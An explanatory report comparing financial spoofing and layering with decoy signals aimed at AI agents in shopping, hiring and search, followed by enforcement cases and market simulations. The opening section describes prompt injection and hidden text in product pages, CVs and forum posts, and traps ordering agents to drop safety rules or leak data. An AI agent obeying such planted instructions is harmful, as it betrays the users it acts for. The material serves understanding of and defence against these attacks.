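# Spoofing and decoy signals aimed at AI agents in markets, shopping, hiring and search

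## Decoy signals and how trading programs and AI agents read them

A decoy signal is information that someone plants to make another party's software act against the interest of the person it serves. Traders did this first, placing orders they meant to cancel so that other traders' programs would misjudge supply and demand. People now use similar tricks on AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that read information and act for someone, such as by buying, ranking or searching. For example, a seller wants a shopping agent to pick its kettle, a job applicant wants a screening agent to pass a weak CV, and a publisher wants a search agent to repeat a claim.

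Although the settings differ, decoys rely on the same conditions in each. A program has to infer something it cannot observe directly, such as the demand for a share or the quality of a kettle, from public signals that a stranger can easily create, and it acts before a person checks. If any of these conditions is missing, the decoy loses most of its effect. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) point out that fake orders in markets can work only to the extent that traders use the order book to decide what to do.

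### The order book and how traders fake it

A limit order book is the public list of untraded offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, define an order as a commitment to trade up to a certain quantity at a certain price or better. A new order trades at once if it meets the price of one already waiting. Otherwise it joins a queue until a counterpart arrives or its owner cancels it. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the midpoint between them is used as the running price.

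The queues carry real information about where the price will go next. Gould and Bonart measured it with a quantity called queue imbalance:

$$I = \frac{n_b - n_a}{n_b + n_a}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of shares waiting at the bid and $n_a$ the number waiting at the ask, so $I$ runs from −1 (only sellers) to +1 (only buyers). The study covered ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014 and found a statistically significant link between $I$ and the direction of the next price move in every one. For the stocks that traded below $50, the imbalance improved up-or-down predictions by about 50 to 60% over a model that ignored the book. For those above $100, the gain was 10 to 30%. Trading programs therefore have good reason to use the imbalance, which is why it is worth faking.

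Some programs trade directly on the balance between displayed buy and sell orders. The law firm Milbank notes in *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* that certain traders and algorithms may buy when buy orders outnumber sell orders, and sell in the opposite case. Suppose a program does this using the percentage of displayed orders that are buy orders, and each order is for one share. The book holds 300 buy orders out of 600, or 50%, so the program doesn't trade. Then someone who has a genuine sell order waiting adds 900 buy orders with no intention of buying. Buy orders now make up 1,200 of 1,500, or 80% (an imbalance of 0.6, if all the orders are at the best prices), so the program buys. The person sells into the new demand and cancels the 900 buy orders. The program calculated both percentages correctly, but its rule wrongly treats every displayed order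 as a sign that someone wants to trade.

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, so that others misread supply or demand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a ban on it to US commodities law. Layering is spoofing with several orders stacked at different prices. A 2026 text from the Council of the EU describes the two together as multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, that help to execute a trade on the other side. The position of the fake orders in the book also determines which programs they can fool. A program that computes Gould and Bonart's imbalance uses only the best bid and ask, so it would miss orders stacked a few steps behind them, while a program that adds up the whole book would count them.

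In quote stuffing, a trader instead sends and cancels a very large number of orders so that rivals' systems slow down or lose track. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, also counts this as spoofing in its *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Its examples of spoofing include orders meant to overload an exchange's quotation system or delay someone else's trade, as well as orders that create false depth or push the price artificially. Quote stuffing could delay the toy program above without distorting its estimate of demand.

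### How an AI agent reads

A trading program reads numbers in fixed fields, while an agent built on a language model reads prose in a loop. The agent starts with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request, such as finding a quiet kettle for under $50. It then fetches material that might help, such as search results and product pages, or CVs if the task is hiring. Fetching documents that match a question and giving them to a model to answer from is called retrieval. Software turns each page or document into text and joins everything into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts what should come next, which may be an answer or an action such as a click, a new search or a purchase. The result of the action comes back as more text, and the loop runs again.

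Nothing in that sequence reliably separates the user's instructions from the material the agent has fetched. Developers add labels to mark which text came from the user and which from a web page, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a passage's source more from how it sounds than from its label. A model can therefore give text on a web page the authority of the user it imitates. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that separators, role labels and written warnings are useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

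Confusing data with commands is an old problem in computing, and engineers have fixed it before. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so people could whistle commands to the switch. A new system in the 1980s fixed this by sending the commands on a separate channel. Similarly, a developer can pass a command and its data to a database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

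Language models have no separate channel for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no internal distinction between "data" and "instruction". Training a model to give priority to its real instructions helps, as does marking outside material. But by this account, both methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and the weakness may never be fully closed in the way SQL injection was. Strict separation would also interfere with ordinary work, because a user who asks an agent to follow the returns procedure on a shop's website wants it to take some instructions from the page.

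### False evidence, prompt injection and hidden text

The one-stream design lets a stranger plant either false evidence or a prompt injection. False evidence is a claim, review, rating, order or news item that its author wants the agent to accept as fact. An agent that accepts it keeps doing the job it was given, but with bad facts. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means placing instructions in material an agent reads to try to change that job.

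Some decoys are also visible to a person looking at the same page. Others are hidden text, which software extracts from a page or document but a human reader does not see, for instance because it is in the page's code or in white type on a white background. The two distinctions are independent, so all four combinations occur.

| | Shopping | Hiring | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence, visible | Invented customer reviews | A degree the applicant never earned | A made-up product comparison on a blog |
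| False evidence, hidden | An invented rating in the page's code | A list of false skills in white type | False claims in a page's metadata |
| Prompt injection, visible | A product description that tells AI agents to choose the item | A cover letter that tells AI screeners to pass the applicant | A forum post that tells AI assistants which site to cite |
| Prompt injection, hidden | The same order, in text the shopper's screen does not show | An order to approve the CV, in text the recruiter cannot see | An order in a comment in the page's code |

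The distinctions matter mainly because they call for different defences. A filter that looks for instructions will miss a fake review, which contains none and reads like any other review. Catching it requires knowing something about the product or the reviewer. Hidden text is easier to detect in principle, since a checker can compare what the software extracted with what appears on the screen. But hidden text does not prove bad intent, because web designers routinely write labels that only screen readers for blind users pick up.

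Some cases are neither false evidence nor injection. A seller who calls a product the industry-standard solution has not given an order and may not have stated anything false. In *AI Agent Traps*, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues treat such loaded phrasing as an attack, on the grounds that wording and framing shift what language models conclude. Advertising has long used the same kind of phrasing, so counting it as manipulation in an experiment is a judgment that readers may not share.

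Most experiments on these decoys report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the decoy produced the outcome the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on which outcome the experimenters count. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark for web agents in which simple injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal against the same agents much less often.

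The success rate also needs a baseline. Suppose a shopping agent picks a certain kettle in 30 of 100 trials when the listing is honest and in 45 of 100 when it contains a decoy. The success rate is 45%, but the decoy raised the kettle's selection rate by only 15 percentage points. The baseline matters a great deal for fake reviews, but less for injections that demand something odd, which an agent would almost never do unprompted. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) avoids part of the problem by separately measuring drift, a change in what the agent concludes. An agent that notices it is unsure and declines to give a verdict does not count as having drifted.

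### The six classes in "AI Agent Traps"

In a 2026 paper, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the broadest classification of such attacks so far, sorting them into six classes by the part of the agent they target.

- **Content injection traps** target perception. They put commands in page code, metadata or image files, where software finds them and people do not.
- **Semantic manipulation traps** target reasoning, through slanted or authoritative-sounding text that contains no overt command.
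- **Cognitive state traps** target memory and learning. The main example is a false statement planted among the documents an agent retrieves from, which the agent then treats as fact.
- **Behavioural control traps** target action. They use explicit commands, for example to drop safety rules, send out private data or start further agents.
- **Systemic traps** target many agents at once. A fabricated financial report might set off simultaneous selling by trading agents, or one person might run a crowd of fake identities to sway a ranking.
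- **Human-in-the-loop traps** use the agent to mislead the person supervising it, perhaps by wearing that person down with requests for approval.

Content injection, semantic manipulation, false statements in retrieval sources, fabricated market news and fake identities are directly relevant to markets, shopping, hiring and search. Behavioural control is relevant when a command changes what an agent buys, ranks or cites. The theft of private data is a separate subject. Traps for human supervisors are also separate, because the decoy's final reader is a person.

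Matija Franklin, the paper's first author, wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The paper is more careful and is a better guide to how real the threats are. It describes some content injection and behavioural control traps as better understood, and the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as a more theoretical danger expected to emerge as agents multiply. It describes one systemic trap, in which harmless-looking fragments combine into an attack, as currently "more hypothetical".

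Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their classes overlap, and sorting by target also leaves some gaps. Their content injection class covers hidden text that contains commands, so a list of invented skills in white type has no obvious place in it. When weighing experiments, it is more useful to ask whether a decoy contains information or commands, and whether people can see it.

### Where the comparison with markets is weak

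A fake order is a binding offer until the spoofer cancels it. In the toy example, a large seller who arrived before the cancellation could have sold the spoofer 900 unwanted shares. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) includes this risk in its model of the spoofer. Fake orders close to the best price move the market more but are more likely to trade, and the spoofer does not place the orders when the expected loss on the fake one is too large compared with the expected gain on the real one. Text on a web page, such as a fake review, carries no such risk because nobody can accept it as an offer and hold its author to it. It can also mislead agents for as long as it stays online.

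An invented degree or a made-up test result is false whatever its author intended, and a sufficiently patient checker could find that out. A spoof order is harder to recognise from the order alone, because whether it is a spoof depends on the trader's intent when placing it. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, and the CFTC's guidance permits cancellation in good faith. Two convicted traders argued on appeal that offers anyone could accept were not false merely because they privately meant to cancel them. The court answered, as quoted by the Securities Industry Commentator, that an order is not a promise never to cancel but does signal an intent to trade. The same appeals court upheld the convictions of three former JPMorgan traders in August 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit upholds convictions of former precious metal traders* (2025).

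The most fundamental difference between the signals that trading programs and AI agents read is their format. An order has a side, a price and a quantity, and no text field, so a spoofer can feed a trading program misleading numbers but cannot tell it what to do. Fake reviews, ratings and news are false evidence, which has a close counterpart in the order book, so evidence from markets can help explain their effects. Prompt injection, which gives an agent instructions, has no such counterpart.

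## Enforcement cases and trading data on spoofing, layering and quote stuffing

An order is a spoof because of the trader's intent, so much of the evidence on spoofing comes from investigators who had to establish that intent. They obtained program specifications, private notes and order records with names attached, which researchers rarely see. The resulting cases show in detail how some traders built decoys for other people's software, but they are much weaker evidence of how much money the decoys cost anyone.

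### What the law requires

The Dodd-Frank ban applies to trading on exchanges and other platforms registered with the CFTC. It defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel. In a civil case, the CFTC must show more than recklessness, according to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the trader knowingly placed orders while intending to cancel them. They don't have to prove that the price moved.

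The ban does not cover shares, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues spoofing in the stock market under older, more general laws against fraud and manipulation.

European law puts more weight on what the orders do. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) compare the US rules with Article 12(2)(c) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. Under the article, placing or cancelling orders can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The article also covers orders that delay a trading system or overload the order book. A European regulator can therefore build a case on the likely effect of the orders, although evidence of intent still helps rebut a trader's claim to have had a legitimate reason for them. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after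 leaving the EU.

The American definition of spoofing, in the Dodd-Frank Act, also leaves a gap because it mentions only an intent to cancel. Cartea and colleagues count a fake order as manipulation even if the trader lets it expire.

### The program in United States v. Coscia

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple described one round of trading in copper futures that shows how the scheme worked.

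Coscia first placed a small sell order at 32755, above the market price. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The rising bids made copper appear to be in demand, and he sold five contracts at 32755. Next he reversed the scheme, placing a small buy order at 32750 and large sell orders totalling 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The apparent glut of sellers brought the price down, and he bought five contracts at 32750 and cancelled the large orders.

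He had gained one tick, the smallest possible price change, on each of five contracts in about two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times. Over the ten weeks he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy", which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The software cancelled the large orders if a set time passed (usually measured in milliseconds), if part of a large order traded, or if the small order traded in full. Coscia gave the small orders no similar protection against being filled.

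The order records matched this design. Prosecutors compared Coscia's large orders with his small ones, and his trading with that of other people.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Orders filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
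| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-speed traders |
| Average order size relative to average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison and two years of supervised release. On appeal he argued that the spoofing ban was too vague to enforce. He said Congress had put the word "spoofing" in quotation marks as though the industry had an agreed definition, but no such definition existed, and the CFTC had not written a rule to supply one. The appeal court held that the words in brackets after the term gave traders the definition they needed. It also thought that having to prove intent kept prosecutors from charging people arbitrarily.

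### Honest traders also cancel most orders

Coscia's best argument was that high-speed traders cancel 98% of their orders and that his intent was not tangibly different from theirs. Many of these traders are market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn the gap between the two prices. They have to cancel and replace their offers whenever the market moves, or someone will trade with them at an outdated price.

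The court replied that whether an order is illegal depends on the trader's intention when placing it. A market maker is willing to trade unless something changes, but Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. Because his own conduct was plainly illegal, he could not defend himself by arguing that the law might cause trouble for a hypothetical honest trader.

The line is harder to draw in software than that answer suggests. Coscia's program cancelled orders on preset conditions, as does much lawful trading software. A fill-or-kill order, for instance, cancels itself unless it trades in full immediately. Ripple distinguished the two by purpose. A trader designs a fill-or-kill order to trade if a counterparty is available, while Coscia designed his large orders to avoid one. Even this test can be hard to apply to a single rule in a program. A market maker may sensibly withdraw the rest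 of an offer after part of it trades, because a better-informed trader may have entered the market.

The difference in how often Coscia's small and large orders traded is stronger evidence than his overall cancellation rate. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Of the traders Redman's team had examined from that period, only Coscia placed both small orders that often traded and large orders that almost never did. The court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing and relied on the evidence as a whole.

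Coscia also asked the Supreme Court to consider whether intent alone can turn genuine trading into fraud, but the court declined to hear the case. The three former JPMorgan traders who lost their appeal in August 2025 had made a related argument. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they argued that their orders misrepresented no "essential element of the bargain". This argument has some merit, since anyone who accepted one of the orders would have got the displayed price and quantity. But the traders aimed to deceive the whole market about supply and demand, and the appeal court ruled that this was fraud.

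Juries have been less predictable than the appeal court. In 2018, a jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former UBS precious metals trader, in a spoofing case.

### Sarao, the flash crash and JPMorgan

The best-known spoofing case, that of Navinder Singh Sarao, is also the one whose effect on prices is most disputed. Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from his parents' house in west London. His software placed large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them with the market, so that other traders could see them but rarely filled them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a Chicago judge sentenced him in 2020 to time served and a year of home confinement.

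When US authorities announced the charges in 2015, they linked Sarao to the flash crash of May 6, 2010, in which US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. His software was running that day, and the authorities said its orders made up at least a fifth of the sell side of the order book for a time.

Sarao switched off his layering program at about 1:40 p.m. Chicago time, just before the steepest part of the crash. In their 2010 investigation, the CFTC and SEC had put most of the emphasis on a mutual fund that used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts when traders were already nervous. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, later reconstructed the day from trading data and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. He may have added to the selling pressure beforehand. His guilty plea established that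 he spoofed, but not how the spoofing affected prices that afternoon.

The largest settlement came in September 2020, when JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million over spoofing by its traders in precious metals and US government debt. The spoofing on the metals desk lasted more than eight years and involved thousands of unlawful trading sequences, according to the Department of Justice's *Former J.P. Morgan Traders Convicted of Fraud, Attempted Price Manipulation, and Spoofing*. About $312 million was restitution for other traders' losses. That is an unusually large official estimate of harm from spoofing, but the bank and the authorities negotiated it, and no trial tested how they calculated it.

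### Bursts of orders in exchange data

Evidence of quote stuffing is mainly statistical, because public exchange data show when orders appear and disappear but not who sent them or why. Researchers therefore look for bursts of orders too intense to be ordinary trading. Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016), in *Quote Stuffing*, searched US share data from 2010 for short periods when a share had far more quotes than usual for that share. They found several hundred bursts on a typical trading day, and over 74% of listed shares had at least one during the year. During these bursts, trading cost more and short-term volatility was higher.

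The bursts may not have caused either effect. News about a company can produce a rush of new quotes, a wider bid-ask spread and a volatile price at the same time. A faulty program can also send thousands of pointless orders by accident.

Data on Nasdaq-listed shares travelled through six channels, assigned alphabetically. In *The Externalities of High Frequency Trading*, Gai, Yao and Ye (2013) found that traffic in shares on the same channel rose and fell together unusually closely, although their companies often had little in common except their initials. This pattern is harder to explain innocently. Deliberate congestion would produce it, because flooding one share with orders delays the data for every other share on its channel. The evidence is still indirect and doesn't identify any trader.

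That is one reason few cases are called quote stuffing. Another is that the US has no separate offence for it, so a prosecutor would charge it as spoofing and would again have to prove what the sender intended. The European rule fits quote stuffing more easily because it covers orders that are likely to delay a trading system.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent case shows that spoofing does not require Coscia's speed. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) charged Mingran Wang, a day trader in California, with manipulating the prices of more than 150 American Depositary Receipts, certificates that let US investors trade shares in foreign companies. The SEC said Wang placed fake orders through one brokerage and traded through another from October 2021 to at least November 2024, and made over $1.3 million. He settled that case and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case covering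 more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. His gains work out at roughly $430 per instance, far more than Coscia made from each round.

Wang chose securities that few people traded. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that each fake order in such securities makes up a larger share of the visible supply or demand, so even a few can move the best price. The government alleges that investigators found notes on his computer about the importance of hiding, along with a cover story, which would be unusually direct evidence of intent. He faced up to five years in prison, and his sentencing was set for September 30, 2026.

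In December 2025 a judge entered consent judgments in the CFTC's civil suit against Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, two former JPMorgan metals traders. Smith has to pay $200,000 and is permanently banned from spoofing, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

Chinese regulators pursue the same conduct and describe it in similar terms. In October 2026 the securities regulator's Guangdong office penalised a futures trader surnamed Cheng for repeatedly placing and cancelling large orders without intending to execute them, while trading in the opposite direction. *获利158万元，罚没634万元！一自然人操纵期货市场领罚单* (East Money, 东方财富网, 2026) reports that Cheng gained 1.58 million yuan in just over a year. The regulator confiscated that sum and added a fine of three times as much.

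The UK's Financial Conduct Authority raised its minimum penalty for market abuse to £150,000 in November 2026 (Professional Adviser, *FCA raises minimum market abuse penalty to £150,000*, 2026). Its plans from June also included bringing crypto assets into the market-abuse regime (Investment Week, *FCA set to raise market abuse penalties and bring crypto into remit*, 2026). Market abuse includes insider dealing as well as manipulation, so the higher minimum does not show that spoofing in particular has increased.

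US enforcement priorities on spoofing have changed more in tone than in substance. David Miller, the CFTC's new enforcement director, said in March 2026 that "the era of regulation by enforcement is over". But the law firm Paul Hastings noted that he kept market abuse among his five priorities and named spoofing as an example of it. Sullivan & Cromwell took Wang's case as a sign that spoofing prosecutions "remain robust". Law firms sell advice on avoiding such prosecutions, though, and one guilty plea is not enough to tell whether prosecutions are becoming more common.

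Coscia, Sarao and Wang all decided to place fake orders. A program that learns from its own trading results might develop a similar pattern without anyone planning it, and Cartea and colleagues report that the Dutch markets regulator and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, are concerned about this. The Dodd-Frank definition would be hard to apply in such a case, because prosecutors would have to find a person who intended the cancellations. EU rules partly avoid the problem by requiring firms to test that their trading algorithms do not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. A regulator can hold a firm responsible for inadequate testing regardless of intent.

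### Losses that the courts could not calculate

At Coscia's trial, three trading firms described their losses. One had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds and another $10,000 in an hour, while Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets put his firm's losses at "probably" the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some traders had left the market for a time. Nobody could calculate the total loss because Coscia had made thousands of anonymous trades on more than one exchange, so the judge used Coscia's $1.4 million gain as a substitute when setting the sentence.

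The appeal court considered this reasonable, and for sentencing it may be, but as a measurement it could be too low or too high. It leaves out the losses of people who traded with each other at distorted prices and of those who stopped trading. It also counts all of Coscia's $1.4 million as earned by spoofing, though some of his small orders would have traded without decoys.

Ordinary exchange data give a rough idea of what a spoofer stands to gain. In Apple shares in April 2023, Cartea and colleagues found that a sell order at the best price had a 19% chance of trading within a second when buy orders dominated the book, compared with 13% when the book was balanced. A spoofer who faked the imbalance might hope for the same improvement. But the data cover all imbalances, most of which presumably came from genuine orders, and buyers may have been responding to news instead of the book.

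The cases are also a skewed sample. Prosecutors favour cases in which they can prove intent, which helps to explain why the cases include a programmer willing to testify and a trader who wrote down his cover story. Surveillance software also affects which traders exchanges notice. Traders who left less evidence are missing, as are those who tried spoofing, found that other programs did not react, and gave up.

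In Chicago, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, which is the closest figure in these cases to an attack success rate. It has no baseline, because nobody knows how many would have traded if he had placed them alone.

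## Market models and simulations, from order books to language-model traders

A simulated market can supply the baseline that the evidence on Coscia lacks. Researchers can run the same trading session twice, with the same traders arriving at the same times, and add a spoofer only the second time. Any difference in prices or profits comes from the fake orders. But the researchers also decide how the other traders respond to the order book, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

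### The Wang–Wellman model

Wang and Wellman introduced their model in 2017 and extended it with two co-authors in 2021. In the model, traders buy and sell a single security whose underlying value moves randomly but tends to return to an average. Each trader arrives at random times, gets a noisy reading of the value and places an order for one unit. Traders also differ in how much they want to hold the security, so they have reason to trade even when they agree on its value.

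Some traders follow a "zero intelligence" strategy. They start from their own estimate of the asset's value and demand a random profit margin. They may accept the best price on offer if it is good enough but otherwise ignore the order book, so fake orders behind the best price cannot mislead them.

The others follow "heuristic belief learning". These learners use recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade. A learner who wants to buy estimates the chance for a bid at price $P$ as:

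$$f(P) = \frac{TBL(P) + AL(P)}{TBL(P) + AL(P) + RBG(P)}$$

- $TBL(P)$ is the number of bids at $P$ or lower that traded. If a lower bid found a seller, a bid at $P$ probably would too.
- $AL(P)$ is the number of asks (sell orders) at $P$ or lower, each from someone willing to sell at that price.
- $RBG(P)$ is the number of bids at $P$ or higher that failed to trade. If a more generous bid failed, a bid at $P$ probably would too.

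A bid counts as a fraction of a failure until it has waited longer than the average time between a trader's visits to the market, and as a full failure after that. The learner then chooses the price that maximises $(v - P) \times f(P)$, where $v$ is the unit's value to the learner. A higher bid is more likely to trade but leaves a smaller gain. Selling learners use a mirror image of the formula.

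Suppose a learner is considering a bid of 100 and remembers six bids at or below 100 that traded, two asks at or below 100, and two bids at or above 100 that failed. It estimates the chance that its bid will trade as 8 out of 10, or 80%. Someone then adds 30 one-unit bids at 101 and leaves them until they count as failures. The learner's estimate for a bid of 100 falls to 8 out of 40, or 20%. The fake bids do not count against prices above 101, so the learner has a reason to bid more than 101.

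The spoofer in Wang and Wellman's model keeps a large buy order just behind the best bid and moves it whenever the best bid changes. They let the spoofer react instantly, so nobody can ever trade with the fake order. In a real market, someone could trade with it before the spoofer moves it.

### Letting the traders choose their strategies

The researchers let the traders choose among eleven strategies, seven of which ignored the order book and four of which learned from it with memories of different lengths. If they had filled the market with traders who learned from the book, spoofing would have worked more or less by design.

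The researchers used empirical game-theoretic analysis to find out which strategies traders would choose. They simulated a mix of strategies thousands of times and recorded the average payoff of each. They then checked whether any trader could do better by switching to another strategy on the list while the others kept theirs. If so, they added that strategy to the mix and tried again. When no trader could gain by switching, the mix was an approximate Nash equilibrium.

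The method has two main weaknesses. The number of possible mixes of strategies grows very quickly with the number of traders, so the researchers approximated markets of 28 and 65 traders with games of four and five players. An equilibrium can also stop holding if someone thinks of a better strategy not on the list.

### Learning from the book helps traders and exposes them

The researchers repeated this analysis in nine kinds of market, which differed in how sharply the underlying value moved and how noisy the traders' readings of it were. In most of them, at least some traders chose to learn from the order book. This was most common when traders' own readings were poor, since they then had more to learn from other people's orders.

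The table gives the traders' total gains from trade in four of these markets, with the share of learners in brackets. A range means the search found more than one equilibrium.

| Market | No learning allowed | Learning allowed, no spoofer | Learning allowed, with spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders, small value changes, accurate readings | 16,929 | 18,198–18,246 (88–98%) | 18,076 (78%) |
| 65 traders, medium value changes, medium accuracy | 39,622 | 42,745–42,807 (56%) | 42,624 (52%) |
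| 65 traders, large value changes, medium accuracy | 40,458 | 42,144–42,383 (32–37%) | 40,091 (0%) |
| 65 traders, small value changes, poor readings | 43,173–43,327 | 42,946 (94%) | 43,061–43,103 (74–80%) |

In the first market, the largest possible gain was 18,389. Traders captured about 92% of it when they could not learn from the order book and 99% when they could. Prices also generally tracked the underlying value more closely when traders could learn. Spoofing reversed only a small part of this improvement, and most traders kept learning from the book, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing.

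Spoofing did much more harm in the third market. Once the spoofer arrived, the search found only an equilibrium with no learners, and total gains fell by about 5%. The harm came mainly from traders no longer using information that had been helping them. The fourth market is an exception to the general pattern, since learning did not raise total gains and spoofing did not clearly lower them.

Wang and Wellman also added the spoofer while holding everyone's strategy fixed, which isolates the effect of the fake orders. Prices rose in every market that contained learners. In the 28-trader markets, learners together lost 184 on average, while the traders who ignored the book together gained 19 because they could sell to learners who overpaid. In the 65-trader markets, learners lost 238 and the traders who ignored the book gained 40.

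The mix of traders affected how long the distortion lasted. When most traders were learners, they treated each other's raised bids as evidence, and the distortion tended to grow. Traders who ignored the order book kept pricing from their own readings, so a market with many of them partly corrected itself.

Spoofing added surprisingly little to the spoofer's profit. In a separate test, a trader who bought one unit cheaply and later sold it made an average of 201.8 without spoofing and 206.1 with it in the 28-trader markets, and 46.3 and 50.5 in the 65-trader markets. This trader dealt in only one unit, so its profits are not directly comparable with the learners' losses. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a spoofer's gain is a good substitute for the harm to others, although it had to serve as one in Coscia's sentencing.

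### Hiding part of the book, or ignoring part of it

In Wang and Wellman's first remedy, the exchange hides the best few price levels on each side of the order book. A spoofer must then place visible fake orders further from the current price, where they have less influence, and finds it harder to tell how many genuine orders stand in front of the fake ones.

Hiding one level of the order book worked fairly well in a market with small value changes and poor private readings. The spoofing trader, now given the choice, went from always spoofing to never spoofing. But the other traders recovered only about a third of their losses from spoofing, because hiding the level also removed some honest information. The confidence intervals for their gains with and without hiding overlap slightly. In a market with large value changes, hiding even one level left traders worse off than they were with a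 spoofer and a fully visible book.

A spoofer could try to find the hidden prices by sending small test orders. In the simulations, this took many attempts, and some test orders traded by accident. The researchers concluded that the effort and risk generally outweighed the gain.

The second remedy, which needs no action by the exchange, is for learners to ignore the price level where fake orders are most likely. They learned most from the best bid and ask, and ignoring a single level behind these did them little harm. When they ignored the right level, the spoofer's effect on prices fell almost to zero. The spoofer could move its orders further back, but orders there moved prices less anyway. Once traders could choose this strategy, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total gains.

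This is the more attractive remedy because it keeps most of the information and any trader can adopt it alone, but the learner has to guess where the fake orders are. The researchers tested only a few kinds of spoofer, all of which kept their fake orders behind a chosen price level.

They also had learners adjust their final prices by a random amount. This raised profits with or without a spoofer but did little to protect against spoofing in particular. Learners did best when they both made this adjustment and ignored a price level.

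An active market maker also offers some protection. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues added a market maker to a similar simulation and varied how closely it placed its orders around the underlying value. Spoofing was much less profitable, and did less harm to others, when the market maker kept the book full near that value. In such markets the spoofers lowered their profit targets and behaved more like ordinary traders. These results fit the case of Mingran Wang, who chose securities that few people traded. Unlike the spoofer in Wang and Wellman's model, the spoofers here did not react instantly, and those that returned to the market too slowly were more likely to have their fake orders filled.

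### Programs that learn to spoof without instruction

In these simulations, the researchers wrote the fake order into the spoofer's program. A firm might also end up with a spoofing program by accident if it told a learning algorithm only to make money. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas work out the mathematical conditions for this in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, the 2023 version of their paper.

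Their program is a market maker that wants profit but dislikes holding a large position. At each step it receives a reward of:

$$u = \Delta W - \alpha q^2$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in its wealth, $q$ is the number of shares it holds (negative if it owes shares), and $\alpha$ sets how heavily it is penalised for holding them. The program observes its own position and whether the book leans towards buyers, towards sellers or neither way. It can place a small or large order on either side, trade immediately at the market price, or do nothing. Waiting orders expire at the end of each step. Cartea and colleagues count a sequence of two actions as spoofing, in which the program places a large order on one side and then an order on the other side in the next step.

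Suppose the program holds two shares and its objective favours holding none. It can offer one for sale now, with the usual chance of finding a buyer. Or it can first place a large buy order, which tilts the order book towards buyers, and offer the share one step later with a better chance. During that extra step, someone may sell to the program and leave it with three shares, so it spoofs only if $\alpha$ is low enough to make that risk acceptable. Spoofing also becomes less worthwhile as the gap between the bid and the ask narrows, because orders waiting in the book earn less.

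Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing is optimal for some values of $\alpha$ if the order book meets certain conditions. An order must become more likely to trade as the book leans further towards the other side. When the book leans towards buyers, sell orders must trade more often than buy orders, and the reverse when it leans towards sellers. They checked six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023, using time steps of half a second, one second and five seconds, and the conditions held for every stock and time step. For Cisco, a sell order at the best price had a 3.8% chance of trading within a second when the book leaned towards buyers, compared with 1.1% for a buy order.

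The conditions in this check require little more than that people buy more eagerly when the order book holds more buy orders than sell orders, which is probably true of most heavily traded shares. If a share meets them, some level of risk tolerance leads to spoofing, but real market makers may not have that level. The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the best possible strategy.

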